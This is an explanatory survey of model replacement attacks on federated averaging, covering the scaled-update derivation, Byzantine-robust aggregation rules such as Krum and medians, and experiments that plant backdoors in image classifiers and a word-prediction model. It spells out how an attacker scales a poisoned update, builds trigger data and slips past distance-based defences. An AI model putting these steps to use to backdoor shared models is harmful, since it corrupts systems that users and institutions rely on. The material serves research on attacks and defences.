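# Model replacement by scaled updates in federated averaging: the attack and its defences

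## How federated averaging works and what each client sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. In its usual form, federated averaging, each owner trains a copy of a shared model and a central server averages the changes. In a model replacement attack, one dishonest participant trains a model of its own choosing, multiplies the difference between it and the shared model by a large number, and sends the result to the server. After the server averages the changes, the shared model is very nearly the same as the attacker's.

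The attack works because the server averages the clients' updates and must send clients the current global model so they can train it. The attacker does not need to break into the server or find a bug.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named federated learning and federated averaging in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold useful text and photographs that their owners would rather not upload. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) still lists averaging as the most widely used way to combine clients' results.

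Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, describes a typical one. The server first picks some of the available participants, called clients. A phone usually counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current global model, G, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers, its parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors. The client subtracts G from its new parameters and returns the difference, called its update. The server combines the updates, adds the result to G, and starts the next round.

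In symbols:

G_new = G + Σ aᵢ · updateᵢ

The sum runs over the clients in the round. Client i's effective weight, aᵢ, is the total factor, including all constants, by which the server multiplies that client's update before adding it to G. An attacker with effective weight a needs a scaling factor of 1/a to replace the model fully, so most comparisons between attack papers depend mainly on the value of a in each.

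McMahan and colleagues average the clients' whole models instead of their updates, weighting each model by the client's share of the training examples. Because the shares add up to one, this gives the same result as adding the weighted average of the updates to G.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced model replacement, uses a = η/n. Here n is the number of all participants, including those not chosen for the round, and η is the server's learning rate, which controls how far G moves in each round. If m clients take part and η = n/m, each client has weight 1/m and the rule is a plain average. The paper's image-recognition experiment had 100 participants, chose ten per round and set η to 1, so a was 1/100 and G moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models. Its word-prediction experiment treated 83,293 Reddit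 users as participants, chose 100 per round and set η to 800, so a was again about 1/100 and both experiments call for about the same scaling factor.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) set a to the server's learning rate times the client's share of the examples held by that round's clients. They used a learning rate of 1, with 30 clients per round that each held roughly 100 images of handwritten digits, so a was about 1/30. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) use the data share alone. Their main experiment had ten clients with equal amounts of data, so a was 1/10.

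### What goes out and what comes back

In ordinary federated averaging, a defender can't hide G from the clients, because averaging works only on models that start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was far worse than either one when they started from different random parameters, but it had a lower error on the full training set than either one when they started from the same random parameters. Parameters in the same position in two unrelated networks need not serve the same function, so their average is close to meaningless.

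Every selected client gets a full copy of the model, G. Avent and colleagues point out that defenders should therefore assume an attacker can read all the parameters. They add that secure hardware inside the client device, which is not part of federated averaging, might limit what the device's owner can see or change. Model replacement depends on the difference between the attacker's model and G, so the attacker needs this copy.

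The server receives only the client's update and, if it weights updates by data, the number of examples the client reports. It never receives the examples, since keeping them on the device is the reason for using federated learning, and it doesn't see the training either. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, someone who controls a client can therefore choose the training data, the number of passes over it and the learning rate, edit the parameters afterwards, and change approach from one round to the next. The frameworks they examined did not check that a client had trained correctly.

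The server could still look for unusual updates, but honest updates can look unusual too. Client data are normally non-IID, meaning that they are not independent and identically distributed samples from a single source, and they differ in kind from one client to the next. Avent and colleagues sort these differences by type. People write the same word with different slants. Kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia and zoos. A parked car in January is covered in snow in one state but not in another, and the same half-finished sentence has different likely endings in different regions. Some clients also have far more data than others.

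A model trained for a while on one person's data becomes specialised to that person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe honest local models as overfitted, inaccurate on their own and far apart from one another, and say that averaging balances out these differences. A server that discarded every unusual update would therefore lose the variety it is meant to collect. It is harder to say how well these differences hide an attacker in practice. Avent and colleagues note that most experiments create non-IID data by splitting an ordinary dataset by label, and that the differences between clients in real systems remain poorly measured. Some experiments leave the differences out. Bhagoji and colleagues, for example, gave all clients the same kind of data, which makes a hostile update easier to detect and so works against their own attack.

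Many systems also hide the individual updates from the server. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explain that a language model commonly has parameters tied to single words, which change only if the client's text contains the word. Anyone who can read the update can therefore tell which words the person recently typed. To prevent this, they propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients hold 5 and 7 and their mask is 40. The server receives 45 and −33, neither of which is informative, and adds them to get 12. The full protocol does this for vectors with millions of entries, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that each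 masked value looks random. It still works if up to a third of the clients drop out midway. *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to do the same job, still starts from these cancelling masks. It identifies their main drawback as overhead, which grows with the square of the number of clients in the original version and more slowly in a successor.

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot tell whether one update in the sum was a hundred times too large, or which client sent it. It can still test the sum and the new global model. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to guard against a prying server, and their analysis assumes that clients follow it honestly. Later researchers added cryptographic proofs that a hidden update stays within a size limit.

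### Bad data, bad updates and backdoors

Attacks on training differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker can tamper only with a client's examples, for instance by changing their labels, and the honest training program then turns those examples into an update. In update poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any list of numbers. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since bad data reach the server only through the update they produce. They suspected that update poisoning is strictly more powerful, but knew of no formal proof. Model replacement requires update poisoning, because the attacker multiplies the update after training, which bad data alone cannot do. However, an attacker may be able to feed bad examples to many more phones than it can take over.

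Some attackers only want to ruin the model, either by preventing it from converging or by steering it to a useless state. Much of the work on defences began with this threat, under the name of Byzantine faults, in which some participants may send arbitrary values. Sun and colleagues consider such attacks easier to detect because the model performs visibly worse.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, known as triggers, while the model performs its main task normally on other inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers that label green cars as birds and handle other cars normally. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". In both cases the trigger is an ordinary input, so a user can set off the backdoor unknowingly. Other backdoors respond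 to a special pattern of pixels, which someone has to add to the image when the model is in use.

Two figures describe how well a backdoor attack has worked. Main-task accuracy is how well the model does the job it is meant for. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. A successful attack raises the attack success rate while keeping main-task accuracy close to that of an unattacked model.

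Main-task accuracy and attack success rate are both hard to interpret without a baseline. Word prediction is hard, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the maximum accuracy for the task at around 20%, so a model that scores 19% may be working normally. In their pixel-pattern test, a 10% success rate meant the attack had failed, because a tenth of the images really were birds. They measured the success of each car backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs held out of the attacker's training data, so a score near 100% is solid evidence about those photographs but weaker evidence about green cars in general. Bhagoji and colleagues mostly tried to change the model's answer on a single image, where a success rate hardly applies, and they reported the model's confidence in the wrong answer instead.

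### Many phones or a few institutions

The size of a and the number of chances an attacker gets depend heavily on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, with up to ten billion phones or other devices, from cross-silo systems, with two to a hundred organisations.

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case of the first kind. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that every Gboard language model in production that learns from user data does so through federated learning with differential privacy (random noise that limits what the model can reveal about any one user). Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that one Japanese model was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5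 million contributed. A plain average over 6,500 phones would give each an effective weight of 1/6,500. Each contributing phone took part in a little over two rounds on average, so someone who controlled a single phone would have had very few chances to attack.

Those figures describe Google's older system, though. In the new one, which Daly and colleagues have put into production, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to servers, which do the training inside trusted execution environments. This hardware shields data from the server's operator and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition that it adopted in 2024. A compromised phone could upload bad examples, but it has no update to multiply, so model replacement as described here does not apply. Daly and colleagues give privacy, speed and reaching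 more phones as the reasons for the change, and do not present it as a defence against poisoning.

The Cancer AI Alliance is a current example of the second kind. It links four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. According to Dana-Farber, their combined records cover more than a million patients. Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects, including a model to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Each centre removes patients' identities from its records, trains the model on about 70% of them and keeps the rest for testing. It sends the resulting parameters to a central location, where the platform merges them and returns the new model for further training.

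If that merger were an equal average, each centre would have an effective weight of one quarter, and a scaling factor of four would be enough for full replacement. An update scaled by four stands out far less than one scaled by thousands. Organisations also tend to take part in every round, as Avent and colleagues observe, so a compromised one can keep attacking throughout training. However, the server knows who its clients are, so unless secure aggregation is in use, anyone who notices a bad update can trace it to the institution that sent it.

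## 2017: One client can set a weighted average to any value

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if a server combines its clients' vectors by a weighted sum, any single client can choose the result. The proof came a year before model replacement was first described, and it explains why no choice of weights can prevent the attack. Later papers usually cite the version that appeared at the NIPS conference the same year, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*.

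The proof concerns distributed training in general, where many machines each estimate the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters changes the model's error fastest) and a server averages their estimates. In federated averaging, the clients send the result of many training steps instead of one gradient, but the server's sum has the same form, so the proof applies unchanged.

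### The lemma and its proof

Suppose n clients send vectors V₁ to Vₙ and the server computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where none of the weights λ is zero. Lemma 1 states that for any vector U, one dishonest client can make F equal to U. If client n is the dishonest one, it sends

Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

The server multiplies the attacker's update by λₙ, which removes the factor 1/λₙ. It then adds the honest clients' terms, which cancel the ones the attacker subtracted, leaving only U. Here λₙ is the attacker's effective weight a, so 1/λₙ is the scaling factor 1/a.

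Suppose five clients with equal weights train a model with one parameter. The honest clients send 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 4. To make the average 10, the fifth client must bring the total to 50, so it sends 46. With millions of parameters, it does the same calculation for each one. The median of these five values is 1, and it would still be 1 if the fifth client sent 46 million.

The attacker in the proof knows every honest vector, can send numbers of any size, and has a fixed, nonzero weight in the server's sum. Most later defences remove one of these conditions. Norm clipping limits the size of updates. If the server cut every value above 2 down to 2, the fifth client could raise the average only to 1.2. Cryptographic size proofs set the same kind of limit on updates that the server cannot read. Filters set the weight of a suspicious update to zero. Blanchard and colleagues mention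 this option in their proof, and add that the server would first need a way to identify the dishonest client. In response to the lemma, they and others proposed robust aggregation rules, which replace the weighted sum itself.

Hiding the honest vectors from the attacker helps much less. Clients in federated learning do not normally see one another's updates, but a fifth client that ignored the others and sent 50 would still bring the average to 10.8. Model replacement relies on this approximation.

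### Krum

Instead of averaging, a server could use the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule can withstand one attacker but not two. One of the two sends a vector distant enough to move the average of all the vectors far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances. If a sixth client in the example sends 100 and the fifth sends 20.8, the average of all six values is 20.8. The squared distances from 20.8 to the other values add up to about 7,800, while the total for every honest value is above 10,000, so the server picks 20.8.

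The server could instead look for the most tightly packed group of n − f vectors, where f is the largest number of attackers it expects, but the number of groups to check grows exponentially. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, is a cheaper way to ignore remote vectors. The server takes three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
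2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With five clients and f = 1, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1 each score 0.04, the updates of 0.8 and 1.2 each score 0.08, and the attacker's update of 46 scores about 4,032. The server therefore uses 1. If the attacker sent a larger number, its own score would rise and the honest scores would not change.

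Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so five clients can tolerate one attacker and 100 clients can tolerate 48. For any honest update, n − f − 2 of the n − 1 others count as neighbours, which leaves f + 1 outside. At most f of those come from attackers, so at least one is honest and at least as far away as every neighbour. Each distance in an honest update's score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest updates. A malicious update can win only if its score is at least as low, and the condition on n ensures that this score includes the distance to at least one honest neighbour. A winning malicious update must therefore lie reasonably close to the honest ones.

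"Reasonably close" depends on how much the honest updates agree. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the chosen update points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient g, provided that

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here d is the number of parameters, √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. The factor η depends on the number of clients and attackers:

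η = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / ( n − 2f − 2 ) ) )

η is about 4.2 for five clients and one attacker. For 100 clients and ten attackers it is about 21, so the proof applies only if honest updates typically stray from the true gradient by less than 5% of its length. This strict requirement gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the error is nearly flat. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that, within that region, attackers can use the noise in honest updates to bias the server's choice.

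Krum is also slow with many clients. Its running time is O(n² · (d + log n)), so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the work. A round with 100 clients has 4,950 pairs to compare, and a round with 6,500 phones, as in the Gboard example, has about 21 million. Each comparison involves every parameter in the model. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) point out in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* that adding clients may not make training any faster, because the server uses only one client's work in each round. Blanchard and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, m-Krum, in which the server picks m updates one at a time, removing each from the list before picking the next, and averages them. This multiplies the computing time by m. The version now known as Multi-Krum scores the updates once and averages the m best.

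With four clients, the condition 2f + 2 < n fails even for a single attacker, so a four-member network such as the Cancer AI Alliance would get no guarantee from Krum. The server can still run Krum, which then selects the update whose nearest neighbour is closest. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that Krum worked well in tests with four clients, but states that the theorem does not cover groups that small.

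### Medians and trimmed means

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studied two rules that treat each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. With the trimmed mean, it drops the largest and smallest values, a fixed share from each end, and averages the rest.

If the server trims one value from each end in the five-client example, it drops 46 and 0.8, and the remaining three average 1.07. Any attack value above 1.2 gives the same result. A very low attack value can pull the result down to 0.93, so the attacker can only move it between 0.93 and 1.07. If the server uses the median instead, one attacker among five clients can move the result only between the two middle honest values. Both are 1 in this example, so the attacker cannot change the median.

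Yin and colleagues remark that a server which ignored its clients and always output zero would be perfectly robust and useless, so they asked how accurate a robust rule can be. Suppose m clients hold n examples each, and a share α of the clients is dishonest. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, in which the error has a single lowest point), they show that no method can do better than an error of the order of

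α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attackers, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. The two terms are equal when ten of 100 clients are dishonest. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and so does the median if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

These formulas leave out the number of parameters. Alistarh and colleagues calculate that the data the median method needs grows in proportion to this number, which is a serious drawback for a model with millions of parameters. Their own method avoids this for convex problems when fewer than half the machines are dishonest. The server keeps a running average of what each machine has sent and excludes any machine that drifts too far from the rest. This suits machines that take part in every round, but phones that take part only once or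 twice would leave the server very little history to judge them by.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define it as the point y that minimises the sum of distances to all the updates:

‖y − y₁‖ + ‖y − y₂‖ + … + ‖y − yₙ‖

The point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the updates is their ordinary mean. Squaring makes an update pull harder on that point the further away it is. Without squaring, every update pulls equally hard at any distance, so an attacker gains little by moving its update further out.

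Chen and colleagues bounded how far attackers can move the geometric median. If at least a share 1 − α of the updates lies within a distance r of some point, with α below one half, the geometric median lies within C · r of that point, where C = 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α). C is about 2.7 with one attacker in five and 6 with two in five. The bound holds however far the attackers' updates are from that point.

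Vector length still matters in practice, because a server normally has to approximate the geometric median, and the approximation error can grow with the length of the longest vector. Chen and colleagues therefore have the server discard very long vectors first, which brings back a size limit. They also apply the geometric median to averages of groups of clients, a method called median-of-means.

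### What the rules cost without an attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with median-based aggregation and no attacker. Its accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 19.3% with ordinary averaging. They explain that such rules limit the influence of any update that goes against the majority, whether or not it comes from an attacker.

The structure of a language model suggests how this could happen. In their model, 94% of the parameters are tied to single words, and a client's update to those parameters is zero for any word it did not use. If fewer than half of a round's clients use a word, more than half of the updates to its parameters are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is also zero and the parameters do not change in that round. An average would have kept a small part of the updates from clients that did use the word.

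All four rules also need more than the sum of the updates, but secure aggregation reveals only that sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that computing medians securely would require a new protocol. They also see a privacy problem in Krum, because the server publishes one client's model as the new global model, and others may be able to reconstruct part of that client's training data from it.

### Backdoors close to the global model

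Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, since a scaled update has no more effect than any other extreme value. But they found that Krum can make a backdoor easier to insert. Krum gives all the weight to one chosen client, so if the server chooses a backdoored model, that model becomes the global model without the attacker having to scale it.

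Krum can select such a model because it chooses the model closest to its nearest neighbours. As training settles down, honest clients' models scatter around G in many directions, so a model near G has closer neighbours than most of them. In an experiment with 1,000 participants in one round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to get its backdoored model selected. They describe Multi-Krum as similarly vulnerable. A backdoor affects a few chosen inputs, so it need not move the parameters far, which makes it hard to detect with a rule based on distance.

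This finding does not contradict the theorem. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training converges, meaning that it keeps reducing the error until it reaches a nearly flat region. Their definition does not cover the model's behaviour on particular inputs, and a backdoored update can point broadly along the true gradient. Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise write that these rules ensure "convergence (but not integrity)". The theorem also assumes that honest clients draw their data independently from the same source, which rules out non-IID data. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are distributed across machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failures.

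This is a sound defence of the mathematics, but it is little help to someone choosing a rule for a federated system. It is also less convincing for the two kinds of median than for Krum. Chen and colleagues cited Google's federated learning as a practical application and warned that outsiders could easily reprogram the phones. Yin and colleagues wrote that federated learning makes security problems worse. Both groups still assumed that clients hold similar data, and Chen and colleagues left unevenly distributed data to future work.

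### Robust rules on uneven data

More recent work assumes that clients' data normally differ. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that Krum's guarantee assumes honest updates form one tight cluster. If they form several, the geometric median can point in a direction that matches no client's update. An ordinary average can too, but an average of gradients at least points in the direction that best reduces the clients' average error.

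In one remedy, called bucketing, the server averages updates in small random groups of clients and then applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less than the individual updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that steps of this kind improve Krum and the medians but add computation and can lower the share of attackers these rules tolerate. For example, two attackers among ten clients send 20% of the updates, but if the server groups the clients in pairs, the attackers can corrupt two of the five averages, or 40%.

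Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured how much robust rules reduce performance on medical data divided as institutions or regions actually hold them. The tests covered heart disease at four hospitals, breast-cancer survival in six regions and skin images from six centres. In the results below, the server guarded against one attacker, although every client was honest, and weighted all clients equally.

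| Rule | Skin images | Breast-cancer survival | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6 | 82.0 | 70.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 80.5 | 72.8 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
| Krum | 23.2 | 69.0 | too few clients |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | 81.2 | too few clients |

The skin-image figures are accuracy averaged over the types of lesion, and the heart-disease figures are ordinary accuracy. The survival figures are the percentage of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Krum did worst wherever it could run. On the skin images, the largest centre held 53.4% of the training data but had no influence under Krum. On the survival data, Krum selected the smallest region, with 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have if it had selected every region equally often. The medians did several points worse than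 the mean on the skin images, but the coordinate-wise median did slightly better than the mean on heart disease.

When one centre attacked the skin-image model, the mean lost 9.4 points on average and the robust rules lost between 2.2 and 5.5. The median started 5.3 points behind the mean, so it finished at most about two points ahead. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise, but no scaled backdoor. The gap could be far larger under that attack. Malkani also used simple linear models, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger networks.

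The results also show that weighting a robust rule can remove its protection. In a weighted median, the server sorts the values and takes the one at which the running total of weights reaches one half. If the weights are shares of the data and one client holds more than half, the median is always that client's value. With honest clients, the weighted median of the skin-image updates was the largest centre's update. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani recommends counting each client equally when choosing or trimming updates, and applying data weights only to the updates that remain.

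Part of the damage in such tests comes from losing an honest client's data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack by also training without the largest centre. Removing the centre lowered scores on the skin images by 7.5 to 10.4 points for the unweighted medians, the trimmed mean and a related clipping rule. When the centre attacked instead, scores fell by another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Without this comparison, those rules would have looked much weaker than they were.

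The mean can even be the more robust choice. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks without a central server, in which each participant combines its neighbours' models. In one test, each of ten participants held images of a single digit, and one participant had false labels. The weighted mean kept its accuracy in both networks tested, while five robust rules were less accurate than the mean in one of them. When every participant has different data, a robust rule may discard honest information that nobody else can supply, and one set of false labels does limited harm to an average.

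The analysis assumes that a poisoned participant's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the true one. False labels can satisfy that assumption, but a client that multiplies its update can exceed that distance. By the 2017 lemma, such a client can set the mean to any value.

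## 2018: Replacing the global model with one scaled update

The attacker in the 2017 lemma knows what every other client will send, but a client in federated averaging sees only the global model G and its own data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a client can ignore the other updates and still bring the new global model very close to a model of its choice by sending one scaled update. They used this method to insert backdoors.

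### The derivation

Suppose m clients take part in a round and the server gives each of them the same effective weight, a. One of them is the attacker. Starting from G, it has trained a model X that does the main task well and also contains a backdoor, and it wants the new global model to equal X. If H is the sum of the honest clients' updates, the server's rule becomes

X = G + a · (attacker's update) + a · H

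Solving for the attacker's update gives

attacker's update = (X − G)/a − H

So far this is the lemma again, with X − G as the value that the attacker wants the server's weighted sum to take. The attacker cannot compute H, because it never sees the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simply drop it. They reason that each honest model strays from G in its own direction, since clients hold different data, and that these deviations begin to cancel as training converges. That leaves

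attacker's update = (X − G)/a

and the model that the attacker submits is G + (X − G)/a.

Putting this update back into the server's rule gives the size of the error:

G_new = G + a · (X − G)/a + a · H = X + a · H

The new global model differs from X by a · H, which is the change the honest clients alone would have made to G in that round. The attacker needs only G, which the server sends to it, and a rough estimate of a.

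### An example with one parameter

Ten clients train a model with a single parameter, and the server takes a plain average, so each update has weight a = 1/10. The parameter is 2, and the attacker wants it to be 2.5. The attacker's unscaled update is 0.5, and its scaled update is 5.

Early in training, the honest clients' updates mostly move the parameter in the same direction. If each of the nine clients sends 0.4, their updates sum to 3.6. Late in training, some updates raise the parameter and others lower it, so the sum might be only 0.03.

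| Stage of training | Sum of honest updates | Result if the attacker sends 0 | Result if it sends 0.5 | Result if it sends 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.6 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.86 |
| Late | 0.03 | 2.003 | 2.053 | 2.503 |

Replacement works best near convergence. Late in training, the scaled update lands within 0.003 of the target, while the unscaled one covers only a tenth of the distance. Early in training, the scaled update overshoots by 0.36. An error of that size can destroy a backdoor, which depends on many parameters having roughly the values the attacker gave them. The honest clients' updates will also be about as large in the following rounds, and will soon overwrite whatever remains of the backdoor.

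The attack assumes that the honest updates cancel out, but they do not always do so. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used the attack to test a defence. All of their clients took part in every round with equal weights, and the honest updates did not cancel. Instead of using the theoretical scaling factor, which is the number of clients, they tuned the factor between 1 and that number. They found that the attack needed a larger factor when the clients' data were more alike, probably because clients with similar data tend to send similar updates, which add up instead of cancelling. Even so, the attack's average success rate on a set of clothing images was 99.7% before they applied their defence. But their attacker took part in every round, so it could correct a poor result in the next one.

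### What happens if the attacker gets the weight wrong

The server does not have to tell clients the number of participants or its learning rate, so an attacker may have to guess a. If the attacker multiplies its update by s, the global model moves a fraction a · s of the way from G to X, plus the honest clients' contribution. In the late-training example, a factor of 5 instead of 10 takes the parameter to 2.253, about halfway to the target. A factor of 20 takes it to 3.003, overshooting the target by about as much as it fell short before the attack.

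The attack still works well when the factor is too small for full replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the factor in their word-prediction task, where full replacement required 100. The attack success rate reached 100% at that value but was already high at smaller ones. This is probably because a word predictor suggests the word with the highest score, so the attacker's word only has to score slightly higher than the others, and the model does not have to reach X. Smaller factors also left the submitted model closer to G and more accurate on the main task.

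The evidence on overly large factors is mixed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that factors well above 100 did not ruin the word predictor's main-task accuracy. But Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that when several clients each attempted full replacement in the same round, training very often diverged and could not continue. When n attackers in a round each scale by 1/a, they move the model n times the intended distance. Lachnit and Karame therefore divided the factor by n. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done much the same by having attackers in the same round split one backdoored update.

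The difference in tasks may explain the different results. The word-prediction attacker trained its model to do only one new thing, so X stayed close to G, and the change was still small after doubling. Lachnit and Karame worked mainly with image classifiers, in which a backdoor may need larger changes throughout the network.

An attacker can also be wrong about a because implementations differ. Lachnit and Karame found that a later attack, DarkFed, assumed a server that divides the sum of updates by the number of all clients instead of the number selected for the round. They trace this rule to a mistake in the original paper on federated averaging, which its authors corrected in a later revision. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, a is 1/100 under the mistaken rule and 1/10 under the corrected one. An attacker who used a factor of 100 against a server that follows the corrected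 rule would move the parameter in the example to about 7.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the exact scaling factor could find a workable one by trial over several rounds. This is feasible for a hospital that takes part in every round, but much less feasible for a phone that the server selects once or twice.

### The image and word-prediction experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on the image and word-prediction tasks described earlier, both of which require a scaling factor of about 100. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

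The image attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, as the honest clients did, plus photographs of one kind of car labelled as birds. Depending on the backdoor, these were 27 photographs of green cars, 18 of cars with racing stripes, or nine of cars in front of a striped wall. The attacker made six passes over its data instead of the usual two and used a lower learning rate, which kept its model X close to the global model G. No honest client had photographs with the backdoor feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the attack does not require this, but that the backdoor fades faster when honest clients hold similar images.

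For the word predictor, the attacker took 1,000 sentences and altered the text so that it ended in the trigger phrase and the chosen word, as in "pasta from Astoria is delicious". The attacker then measured the training error only on that last word. An honest client measures the error on every word, so its training changes far more of the model's behaviour.

In the main test, one attacker took part in a single round, after five normal rounds and before 95 more. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100% as soon as the server averaged the updates, then declined gradually. The attack did not reduce main-task accuracy. When the attacker used the same poisoned data but did not scale its update, the backdoor never appeared, much as the unscaled update in the example hardly moved the parameter.

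One update can carry several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the word predictor on ten trigger sentences at once, and the new global model predicted the attacker's chosen word at least 90% of the time for each. Main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. However, the update had a larger norm, which would make it easier to detect with a size check.

The wording of a backdoor also affects the norm of the update. With a scaling factor of 80, the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" update had a norm of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with "palatable" raised this to 89.5, because the model had to learn to suggest a word it seldom predicts. Replacing "is" with "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. A limit on the norm would therefore stop some backdoors more easily than others.

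The pixel-pattern backdoor needed much more data. The attacker had to train on 20,000 clean images, or the model labelled most pictures as birds whether or not they carried the pattern. The training set had 50,000 images, so an average client held 500. An attacker would have to get the rest from elsewhere, which is easy for everyday photographs but may be hard for medical scans.

### Comparison with data poisoning

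In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all clients and attacked whenever the server selected a compromised client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds and compared it with the rate for ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker did not scale the updates.

| Task | Clients needed with model replacement | Clients needed with data poisoning | Result |
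|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1% | 20% | Similar, high success rates |
| Word prediction | 0.01% | 2.5% | About 50% success |

On the image task, 1% is a single client, which the server would select in about ten of the 100 rounds. On the word task, 0.01% is eight of the 83,293 users. The server draws 100 users per round, so it would select one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds. An attacker selected this rarely can maintain a high average backdoor accuracy only if the backdoor lasts for many rounds after each attack.

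The size of the advantage on the word task is uncertain because Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for data poisoning. They report 400 poisoning clients out of 80,000 (0.5%) in the introduction, but 2.5% in the results, which would be about 2,000 clients. Replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) have since repeated the basic result with new code in *BackFed*, a benchmark that compares attacks and defences under the same conditions. They built it after finding that earlier studies used different settings and sometimes contained programming errors. In their test, the attackers took part in only one round and scaled their updates to replace the global model. With plain averaging, the attack success rate was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. The test confirms that scaling works, but it does not show that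 one client is enough, because the attackers made up 10% of all clients.

### How long the backdoor lasts

After the attack, honest clients keep training the model, and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor for 10,000 rounds and inserted the same backdoor at different points. Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after about round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early on, the clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates add up to large changes. Later updates mostly reflect the quirks of individual clients, which largely cancel when the server averages them.

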